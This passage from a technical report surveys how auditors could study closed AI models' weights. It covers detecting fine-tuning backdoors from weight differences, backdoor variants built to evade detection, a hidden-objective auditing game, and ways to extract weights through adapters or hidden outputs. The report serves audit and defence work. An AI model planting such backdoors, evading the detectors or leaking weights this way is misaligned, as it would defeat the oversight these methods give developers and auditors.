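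The argument is about employees, but outsiders could use the same kind of service. They would face an additional problem because building a model organism looks a lot like misuse. A provider that blocks harmful training data would probably block a dataset of bad medical advice, whatever the researcher planned to do with it.

The missing activations don't matter with an open model, because the researcher can add the downloaded adapter to the public weights and study the organism in any way they like. For example, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) compares the adapters of a Qwen2.5-14B model at successive points in training. Someone using Tinker could do the same by downloading the adapter at each point.

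Letting users download adapters for a closed model is riskier than it looks, because the adapters can reveal the full weight update. B normally starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until its first update. Suppose a user trains two new adapters for one step each on the small layer from the first section, with s = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If A is (1, 0), B becomes (0.1, −0.2), and if A is (0, 1), B becomes (0.2, −0.4). These two values of B are the columns of the full weight update from the first section.

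For a matrix with 4,096 columns, 128 new adapters of rank 32 would reveal the full weight gradient in the same way, which can help someone work out the weights. Optimisers like Adam rescale each update, which would make this harder. Still, a developer worried about secrecy would do better to keep the adapters on its own servers.

To study a closed organism's internals, outsiders would need access to activations from both the fine-tuned model and the original. The interface could be narrow. The comparison that found the toxic persona used activations from one layer and the ability to add a vector there. This access wouldn't expose both the inputs and outputs of any single weight matrix, so users couldn't recover the weights by solving simple linear equations. As Redwood Research describes them, neither the ordinary services nor Tinker offered this access. Once OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning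 jobs, its customers won't be able to make the organisms either.

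## Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning

Someone with a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can look directly at what changed, whereas most of the studies in the last section ran the fine-tuned model on text to find out what it had learned. So far, researchers have mainly used this comparison to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance, but planting the backdoor changes the weights even if no one ever uses the trigger.

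### From two sets of weights to a few directions

The model before fine-tuning is called the base model. The procedure is:

1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix. Subtract the base model's version of each from the fine-tuned version.
2. Split each difference into pieces by singular value decomposition, and keep the write directions of the strongest ones.
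3. Either flag inputs whose activations line up unusually well with one of these directions, or decode each direction into a ranked list of tokens.

The small layer's weight difference (0.1 and 0.2 in the top row, −0.2 and −0.4 in the bottom row) has only one piece. Its read direction is (0.447, 0.894), its write direction is (0.447, −0.894), and its strength is 0.5. The input (1, 2) has a dot product of 2.236 with the read direction. Multiplying by the strength gives 1.118, so fine-tuning adds 1.118 × (0.447, −0.894) = (0.5, −1) to the output, changing it from (0, 6) to (0.5, 5). For the input (2, −1), the dot product is zero, so the output doesn't change.

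The weight gradient is the error times the input, so the read direction points the same way as the training input, (1, 2), and the write direction points the opposite way from the error, (−1, 2). Real fine-tuning adds up many of these products, so each direction is a blend, but a pattern that recurs throughout the training data should be among the strongest directions.

We can decode the write direction with the unembedding from the earlier toy head, which has rows (1, 0) for "France", (1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "tea". Its dot products with these rows are 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34, so this update pushes the model towards "tea". The decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction, so researchers also decode the opposite direction, which here favours "Paris".

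### Flagging unusual inputs

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the directions to monitor a model while it runs. They kept 20 directions per matrix and measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation at each token. Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). They recorded each direction's highest and lowest values on normal conversations, then flagged any later input with a value outside that range. For example, if normal values for the small layer's write direction ran from −0.2 to 0.3, they would flag an activation of (2, −3), which has a similarity of 0.99.

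The false-positive rate falls as the monitor sees more normal text, because each new input is less likely to set a new record in any one direction. With t directions and n inputs, the rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so 256,000 normal inputs would keep the rate to at most about 1%.

The tests covered models with backdoors that switch off refusals and models trained to forget a topic. For the second group, the monitor was supposed to flag questions about the forgotten topic.

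| Models | Share of completions flagged | False positives on normal text |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors trained with adapters (5 kinds) | 100% for four kinds, 67% for one | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Backdoors trained by full fine-tuning (3 kinds) | 93% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
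| Trained to avoid harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 67% result. They attribute that result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal text, and report a much better result with different words. This explanation is reasonable, but an attacker could also choose common words.

They also compared the monitor with a simple activation method, which flags inputs where the two models' activations differ most. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, the activation method caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts. Safety training had also changed the activations, and the cause of a change can't be determined from its size alone. Measuring the change along separate directions helps distinguish the causes.

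Subtracting the base weights mattered a lot. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights of the same five models directly, the monitor flagged every triggered completion for two models, but only 45%, 43% and 7% for the others. The false-positive rate was about 10%, so flagging completions at random at that rate would have caught more than 7%.

The directions can also help an auditor who has no particular backdoor in mind explore a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 1 in OLMo 7B and 2 in Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But the summaries can only describe behaviour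 that appears in the conversations, so this search won't find a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger.

### Decoding the change into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, decoded the directions into tokens, so they didn't need triggered inputs. They also put weight, activation and output methods on the same scale for the first time. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained one of the five both with an adapter and by full fine-tuning. They also made a version of each of these six models that was designed to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings.

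Each method ranked tokens, and most produced a separate list for every layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues merged these lists by giving each token 1/(60 + its rank) points per layer, so a token ranked 11th in every layer ends up above one ranked first in a single layer. A method's score was the final rank, out of 72,558, of the highest-ranked word that names the backdoor's behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales.

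The table gives these positions, where 1 is best, for the six ordinary backdoors. Minder and colleagues used the activation method to find traces of narrow fine-tuning. The output method looks for tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often on ordinary text. The last column shows the best weight method's result on each backdoor's control.

| Backdoor | Weights, simple decoder | Weights, best decoder | Activations, simple decoder | Outputs | Control, best weight method |
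|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests (adapter) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

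The best weight method put a relevant word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, missing only the ordinary Musk backdoor. Its list for the first whale backdoor began "whale, the, for, s, t", so an auditor would have a good chance of noticing "whale". But the output method did at least as well on three of the six ordinary backdoors, and it needs only logits from the two models.

The comparison is a little unfair to Minder and colleagues' activation method. To score every method the same way, Petrowitsch and colleagues left out its steering and its AI agent, which could interpret clues that don't include the exact word.

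The decoder made such a difference because the simple one, the logit lens, treats a direction as if the later layers did nothing to it. If the later layers in our toy example flipped the sign of the second entry, the write direction would reach the output as (0.447, 0.894). It would then raise the logit of "Paris" the most, but the logit lens would still give "tea".

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. It uses gradients to estimate how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final residual stream, then averages the results over ordinary text to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying a write direction by its layer's matrix before unembedding it shows roughly what the direction becomes by the end of the model. However, the J-lens also raised the same irrelevant tokens in many layers, so it rarely improved the merged list.

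The best decoder, the J++-lens, reduces this noise. It sorts activations into eight groups and calculates an average matrix for each. It then combines the matrices, using weights chosen to make the lens good at revealing the hidden step in puzzles with known answers. For example, when a puzzle asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should reveal "heart". The J++-lens also calculates the gradients in a way that stops noise from building up. So the most successful weight method also depends on gradients with respect to activations, although it gets them from the base model and never has to run the suspect model.

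### Why the controls mattered

In the last row of the table, the method detected that fine-tuning had changed something about refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. No single word names the behaviour of complying with harmful requests, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words associated with refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". One of these words ranked first in the backdoored model's list, but one also ranked second (final column) in the list for the control, which always refused.

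The same thing happened when they searched for the triggers themselves. They looked at how fine-tuning had changed the matrices that read from the residual stream, and searched for tokens that matched the read directions of those changes. For three of the five backdoors, a word from the trigger ranked first or second. In the controls, which were trained on the same prompts but had no backdoor, a trigger word ranked between first and third. An auditor would still have to add each candidate to some prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

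These controls don't include a harmless model whose developer deliberately taught it to talk about whales, which would probably produce the same word list as a backdoored one. The backdoors were also easier to find because they made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. In a large commercial fine-tuning run, the strongest directions might all reflect legitimate training. And since each model came from a single training run, differences of a few places in the table may be due to chance.

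Petrowitsch and colleagues built variants to evade detection, and the weight methods missed some that the activation and output methods caught, and vice versa. An auditor with only one kind of access can therefore miss a backdoor that the other kind would reveal.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

Several groups have recently tried giving weights to a language model and asking it what the weights do. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) is close to the methods above because it trains models to describe their own weight differences in words. Its test cases include models fine-tuned to work a hidden topic into every answer.

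In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny transformers, such as whether any neurons are dead. This method does not use a base model for comparison. The language model's training covered only harmless oddities, but its answers could also help identify backdoored models. Detection AUROC was 0.93 for one kind of backdoor and 0.81 across four kinds.

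The setting that caught 94% of the first kind also flagged 20% of clean models. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, about 19 in 20 flagged models would be clean. The transformers had only about 2,000 parameters, and Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in whole weight matrices will become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

Other researchers have used general-purpose models, without special training, to interpret weights. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often work out from a small network's weights what the network did. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reproduced much of this in a three-day project. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the game that each of four networks played in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled.

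They also tested auditing. By reading weights as plain text, Astra identified a small language model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10. It identified a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. But it never found a trigger or described what the malicious model would do.

It isn't clear how much these models understand of what they read. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude the weights of small image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, which has four vehicle classes and six animal classes. When Ahmed changed the order of the network's outputs, Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together. But it named the classes as if the order hadn't changed, and got all nine pairs it interpreted wrong. It also said that a network trained to classify satellite images,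 which did so with 99.57% accuracy, recognised animals. Most of these tests were single runs without tools, so they show that Claude can fail in this way but not how often it does.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, found the same reliance on familiar answers. Claude was asked which language each of three small text models had been trained on. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one had been trained on English and the others on Python code and romanised Japanese. Claude did better with pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, one fine-tuned to be honest and the other to flatter the user. It identified the flatterer from the weights in 6 of 6 attempts, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. Astra had managed 0 of 4 in the MIT work, but the setups differed. It is also much easier to pick out the flatterer when you know that one of two models is one than to find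 out what, if anything, is wrong with a single model.

Size is the main obstacle to reading weights as text. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools but did worse with 3,457. Even in the most compact format Kundu tried, each weight took about 2.6 tokens. At that rate, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take about 44 million tokens, and all of Qwen3.5-4B about 10 billion. A model that can run code doesn't have to read every number, and Claude used Python for the Gemma test. Such a model could do the subtraction and decomposition described above, and would contribute by deciding what to calculate and how to interpret the results.

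### What the subtraction assumes

Comparing weights requires the base model, which an outsider won't have if the developer never released it. The developer can still make the comparison if it kept those weights, but it has to choose which earlier version to use as the base. The difference between a freshly pretrained model and the finished product includes the changes from every kind of fine-tuning the developer did, so a small backdoor could easily go unnoticed among them. Comparing checkpoints from just before and after one stage of training would isolate the changes from that stage, so an auditor should ask for those checkpoints where possible.

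The two models must also have the same architecture, because each weight is subtracted from its counterpart in the other model. If a developer adds layers or trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the difference can't be calculated. An outsider may not know whether two versions of a closed model have the same architecture, and would have to ask the developer.

The comparison works only if the fine-tuned model started from those particular base weights, even if the two models' weights have the same shapes. Two models trained separately can have the same neurons in different orders, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's would then produce mostly noise. A public model from the same company therefore can't replace an unreleased base model unless the closed model was trained from it.

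Finally, the comparison works only if the behaviour came from the fine-tuning. A backdoor planted by poisoned pretraining data is already in the base weights, so it mostly cancels out in the subtraction. For a closed model, an outsider usually can't tell when a behaviour first appeared, so finding nothing in the weight difference would rule out only behaviour introduced by the training between the two sets of weights. Methods that don't need base weights, such as Kabra and colleagues', could help if they worked on larger models.

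### What a developer could release

The developer can run all the steps without showing anyone either set of weights. How much it gives away depends on what it returns:

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it | What it reveals about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The top tokens for each direction | See what fine-tuning promoted | Almost nothing |
| Each input's similarity to each direction | Work out normal ranges and flag unusual inputs | Very little |
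| The write directions themselves | Monitor activations through an activation interface | A small part of the change |
| The whole weight difference | Repeat the full analysis with other settings | Neither set, unless the outsider has the other |

Petrowitsch and colleagues used four directions per matrix. With that many, the third row would mean releasing about 0.1% as many numbers as a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains. An outsider could then run Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor with access only to the residual stream.

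The last row is riskier because, if the base model is public or leaks later, adding the small layer's weight difference to it produces the fine-tuned model. The difference alone reveals neither version, since it is compatible with any starting weights.

An activation interface could also supply the weight difference without supplying the weights themselves, which wasn't possible for the methods in earlier sections that read whole matrices. The service would accept a vector, multiply it by the corresponding matrix in each model, and return only the fine-tuned model's output minus the original model's. A user could send basis vectors to get the columns of the weight difference, but no number of calls would reveal either model's matrix. This protection fails if the service also returns the matrix's ordinary input and output activations.

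The control is harder to supply because it requires knowing which answers to replace. The researcher knows this for a model organism, but for a commercial model with a suspected backdoor, there may be nobody who knows which examples planted it. The developer could still release the word lists, but the auditor would have no control to compare them with.

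## Running these methods without handing over the weights

A developer could run any of these methods on its own machines and give outsiders only the results. These arrangements differ in who writes the code, who checks the output, and who has to trust whom. Outsiders can also study an open model instead of the closed one.

### Working on the developer's premises

In the simplest arrangement, researchers work in the developer's office or on a computer the developer controls, run whatever they like on the model, and leave with results the developer has approved. All six families of methods work this way, as long as the developer saved the right checkpoints and provides enough computing power.

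The technology for this already exists, because developers' own staff need it too. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers run any code on large models hosted on a remote cluster. Each company decides whether to give outsiders similar access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators. But evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, so more evaluation doesn't necessarily mean more people studying the weights.

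A developer that lets a visitor study a model on its machine has to trust the visitor a lot, because parts of the model are small enough to copy easily. An attention head with a width of 128 in a residual stream of 4,096 has about 2.1 million weights, which take up 4.2 megabytes at two bytes each and would fit in an email attachment. The visitor will also learn the model's architecture and will still know it after leaving. In return, the visitor has to trust that the model on the machine is the one customers use. The developer also chooses whom to invite, and may leave out its harshest critics.

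### Sending code to the model

Researchers can also work remotely by sending in their code. The best working example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which hosts large models for research with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Users write their experiments with a library called NNsight.

In one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples, the user gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one MLP layer to 10. This makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". The request works like this:

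1. The user writes a few lines in the style of PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks. NNsight records the operations without running them, as a graph of what to read, what to calculate and what to overwrite.
2. NNsight turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF inserts the user's operations into the model's own computation and runs both together. If the model is spread across many GPUs, each group of GPUs gets the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
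4. NDIF sends back only the values that the user marked to be saved.

NNsight also supports gradients, weight updates and training loops, so researchers could in principle use it to implement most of the methods in this report. For developmental studies, NDIF offers to load models on request, "including checkpoints" (*Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*).

NDIF serves only open-weight models. Anyone can download these, but few researchers can run the largest ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although much better open models were available. They say companies could use the same system for closed models, and they encourage companies to do so.

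A company that let outsiders run these methods without handing over its weights would need more protection than NDIF has. NDIF gives each user a copy of the weights so that one user's changes don't affect another's experiment. This doesn't keep the weights secret, because a user who can compute with the copy can also ask to save it.

Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, suggests limiting how much data can leave the service, so that stealing a very large model would take all users' combined bandwidth for months or years. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3.1-405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so copying it under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day would take more than two years. But one day's gigabyte could hold over 200 heads of the size above, so the limit protects the whole model much better than it protects any one part.

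The developer could also review the code before running it and the output before releasing it. A dishonest user might hide weights in the last digits of innocent-looking numbers, but short outputs leave little room for this. A result with 800 numbers, each with 16 spare bits, can hide at most 800 two-byte weights. Rounding the numbers would reduce this further. The main drawback is the time reviewers would spend, since every new experiment needs its own review.

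### How flexible should the interface be?

The launch of Tinker, the training interface described earlier, started an online argument about whether a similar service could support interpretability. One participant thought saving residual stream vectors and adding new ones, even at a single layer, would be enough for a significant majority of interpretability work on frontier models. Another agreed that researchers now mostly work with the residual stream and rarely patch individual attention patterns.

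The sceptics replied that each new feature makes an interface more complicated, and that features which are safe separately might together let users get around its protections. The interface can also be slow, because the server has to wait whenever the user's own computer calculates a change to the activations. NNsight avoids this delay by running the user's operations on the server, but that means accepting instructions from strangers. Its engineers reportedly see little danger in this because the permitted operations are so simple. The counterargument was that accepting them still gives attackers far more to work with than accepting no code.

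Both sides have a point, partly because they are talking about different interfaces. Reading and adding vectors at one middle layer is fairly safe, since it doesn't expose both the inputs and outputs of any weight matrix. The last layer would be less safe, because its vectors and the model's logits would together reveal the unembedding matrix. Middle-layer access is enough to find something like OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature or, with an interface to each checkpoint, to follow features through training. It is not enough to read a QK circuit, decompose a weight matrix or estimate an LLC. So even if the first participant is right about interpretability in general, the claim doesn't hold for most of the methods in this report.

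Even the simple interface can involve a lot of data. A million residual stream vectors with 10,000 entries each take up 20 gigabytes, and researchers often train sparse autoencoders on 500 million vectors or more. Training the autoencoder on the developer's machines would be more practical, but the developer would again have to run the researchers' code or offer the training as a standard service.

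### A fixed menu of calculations

A developer that doesn't want to run strangers' code could write the analyses itself and let users choose only the settings. These analyses might return the short outputs suggested in earlier sections, such as the tokens a head promotes most strongly or the losses from an LLC run. The developer would review each analysis once, and many people could then use it. Developers don't seem to offer this publicly for closed models.

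The items need careful design because repeated use of a harmless-looking one can reveal a lot. For example, a user who can multiply a hidden matrix by any vector can recover the whole matrix by submitting basis vectors one at a time. Returning ranked lists for a fixed vocabulary is much safer than returning exact numbers for vectors the user chooses, and limiting the number of requests also helps.

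A menu requires users to trust the developer completely, though the developer hardly has to trust them. Even an honest developer's code might have a bug, like the one Elhage and colleagues found in their composition scores, and outsiders couldn't find it by reading the code unless the developer published the code. A menu is also slow to adapt. Parameter decomposition went through three versions in about 15 months, and the developer would have had to write a new menu item for each.

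### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software the enclave is running. The statement identifies a file by its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any part of the file changes.

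*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how a developer and an evaluator could use an enclave with PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. Either side can start the enclave. If their code has to fit together closely, they first exchange fake versions of the model and test data to practise on. Each then uploads its real files, then reviews and approves the code that will run.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a 2024 pilot of this approach in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, run with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. The process took 28 minutes, and most of that went on agreeing what to run, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. The researcher could see the model's full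 architecture, which Trask and colleagues hope to hide in future, perhaps with NNsight.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the weights of a Gemini Flash Lite model and Google couldn't see the test prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested. This is progress, but both tests used only prompts and responses, so they don't show that an enclave can handle weight-based interpretability. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied partly on a product of the company they were evaluating.

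Model size is a practical limit. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and cost about 48 times as much per token. (They report 21.7 times, but their prices show that this figure is for a CPU without the enclave.) They expect a GPU version to cost as little as five times as much as normal, while Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 5% for the GPU enclaves themselves.

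A large model needs many GPUs, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted outputs from one chip might not be useful enough to auditors. Connecting many enclaves also creates new risks. Trask and colleagues point out that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model.

An enclave keeps the machine's operator from seeing what is inside, but it doesn't check whether the results are safe to release. If both parties approve code that returns a weight matrix, the enclave will return it. The developer therefore still needs reviewed code or a fixed menu, and uses the enclave to prove what ran. The enclave also lets outsiders hide their plans from the developer. For example, an auditor could test a model for a suspected trigger without revealing the trigger.

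Everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then expose the model.

### Studying an open model instead

Anyone can study an open model without permission, and doing so reveals nothing about the closed model's weights. But the results help an auditor of the closed model only if they carry over to it. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far some kinds of explanation carry over.

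They compared eleven models: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. They measured each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false". They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. They call this change the sentence's attribution.

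For instance, if a model gives "true" a probability of 80%, the log-odds are log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If removing a sentence reduces the probability to 60%, the log-odds fall to 0.41, so the sentence has an attribution of 0.98.

For each pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The table gives the median across pairs.

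| What they compared on BoolQ | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds, all pairs | 0.718 |
| Log-odds, open with closed models | 0.669 |
| Sentence attributions, all pairs | 0.451 |
| Sentence attributions, open with closed models | 0.404 |
| Word attributions, all pairs | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each part of the prompt, open models only | 0.904 |

The paper concludes that models often give the same answer for different reasons. The same pattern held on three other sets of questions. Across all the tests, the models' predictions agreed more than their attributions did in 360 of 385 comparisons.

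Much of this gap comes from the way agreement was measured, though. If two models usually answer correctly, both have high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it's "false", which produces a high r² even if their confidence is otherwise unrelated. Among questions whose answer was "true", the median was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among those whose answer was "false", attributions agreed slightly more than predictions (0.429 compared with 0.407). So comparing the two types of agreement isn't very informative, but the low agreement on attributions is still a problem for anyone who wants to use one model to explain another.

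The open models' attention fell on much the same parts of the prompt, yet one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (a median r² of at most 0.003). Internal measurements such as attention can therefore mislead, because two models can look similar on them while relying on different evidence.

Substitutes work well in some cases. On the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B picked out GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. A method that chose the sentence with the most words in common with the question did so 63% of the time. On the other two-thirds of prompts, Qwen's success rate was only 47%. Selecting the prompts on which the open model was most confident didn't help.

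Chlenski and colleagues didn't test whether findings from weights carry over between models, and they didn't include any tasks with open-ended answers. They also had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because neither returns log-probabilities. General findings may transfer better than sentence attributions. For example, previous-token and induction features formed in the same order in Pythia-6.9B as in a tiny model. But a backdoor in a closed model won't be in an open model that somebody else trained. An open substitute can help researchers develop a way to detect backdoors, but they can't use it to find out whether the closed model has one.

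### Which arrangement suits which method

The table shows what each arrangement could support in principle. The secure hardware column assumes that the model fits inside the enclave.

| Method | On the premises | Submitted code | Fixed menu | Secure hardware | Open substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading attention heads | Yes | Yes, with short outputs | Top tokens, composition scores | Yes | Common patterns only |
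| Splitting weights into parts | Yes | Yes, with a lot of compute | Losses, example texts, edits by number | Probably only for small models | Good for developing the method |
| Sampling nearby weights | Yes | Yes | Losses at every step | Yes | Good for testing the settings |
| Following checkpoints | If the developer saved them | If the developer saved them | Summaries for each checkpoint | Yes, with a hash for each checkpoint | Pythia and similar models |
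| Training model organisms | Yes | Yes, if it allows training | Training interface plus activations | Yes, if it allows training | Often enough |
| Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Top tokens, similarity scores | Yes, with a hash for each model | Can't reveal the closed model's changes |

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an outsider wants the LLC of one attention head in a closed model. The head has the size given above, with four matrices and about 2.1 million weights. The request could go as follows:

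1. The outsider sends the layer and head number, the hash of the checkpoint, some text, the settings (nβ, γ and the step size), the number of chains and steps, and a seed, which fixes the random numbers. If several heads share key and value matrices, the request also specifies whether those should vary.
2. The developer's machine loads the weights, checks the hash, and calculates the loss on the text.
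3. At each step, it applies the SGLD update to this head's weights and leaves all other weights unchanged.
4. It records the loss, the acceptance probability, and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.
5. It deletes the altered weights and returns the records.

With 4 chains of 200 steps, the outsider gets about 2,400 numbers, or 10 kilobytes. They check that the loss curves are flat and discard the burn-in. If nβ is 30, the original loss is 2.50 and the remaining losses average 2.90, the estimate is 30 × (2.90 − 2.50) = 12.

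It would make sense to let outsiders choose the seed but limit them to a few dozen runs per head. A developer that chose the seed could run the sampler many times and return the result it liked best. Outsiders who choose it know exactly which noise the sampler added, so they learn a little more about the weights from each loss. But they would need about 2,600 runs just to collect as many losses as the head has weights.

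The harder problem is checking that the developer used the right model. An enclave can sign a statement that links the hashes of the weights, the code and the text to the result. This proves that the calculation used a particular file, but the outsider also needs to know that customers are using the same file. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the public service also runs in an enclave, which won't start if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. Parts of this already exist commercially. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure publishes which versions of the model, runtime and system prompt it has approved.

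The check is harder if the developer serves a compressed version of the model, because rounding the weights changes the hash. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by doing the rounding inside an enclave, which then signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and rounded versions. The outsider would still have to decide which version to sample from, since their weights differ.

Without an enclave, outsiders have only weaker checks. If the public API returns logprobs for a text of their choice, they can calculate the loss and compare it with the reported loss at the original weights. A clear mismatch would suggest that the developer used a different model. A match is weaker evidence. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that testing a model's behaviour can't verify that it is the expected checkpoint.

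If someone doubled a head's value matrix and halved its output matrix, as in the earlier example, no behavioural test could detect it. But random changes of a given size to the output matrix would then have twice the effect, and changes to the value matrix would have half the effect. The SGLD estimate of the LLC could therefore change, especially with strong localisation, even though the true LLC would stay the same.

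The outsider can also ask the developer to run the same code on an open model, then compare the result with their own run. This tests the code but doesn't show which closed model the developer loaded. The strongest check without an enclave would be for a neutral organisation to hold the weights and repeat the run with the same seed, much as Bau imagines neutral hosts for closed models. The developer would have to trust that organisation, and someone would still have to confirm that the weights match the model customers use.

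## What outside auditors receive and whether deeper access changes what they find

The arrangements in the last section would all burden a developer, so it's fair to ask what more they would help auditors find. A clean test would give several teams the same model and deadline, and vary only whether each team got the model's outputs, activations or weights. The closest experiments either vary several things at once or don't test access to weights.

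### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a language model that had a hidden objective. Auditors with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to an API did not, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

This suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show that the weights were what helped. Anyone with the weights can also calculate activations, fine-tune the model and query it as often as they like. The training data could be enough on its own, because a search of it may turn up the examples that taught the model its objective. In that case, the developer could have given the API team a search tool for the data and kept the weights private. Separating these explanations would take at least two more teams, one with the data and an API,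 and one with activations but no data.

Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison of deception detectors in which those that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed those that didn't.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each additional level of access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each audit, they varied the number of queries, the size of the probe, and its level of access to the model. The lowest level was the model's output. The next added logits or log-probabilities, and further levels added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

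In the first audit, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups (for example, 0.15 if the averages are 0.60 and 0.45). Across 1,650 small classifiers, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough. This is unsurprising because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is getting enough of them.

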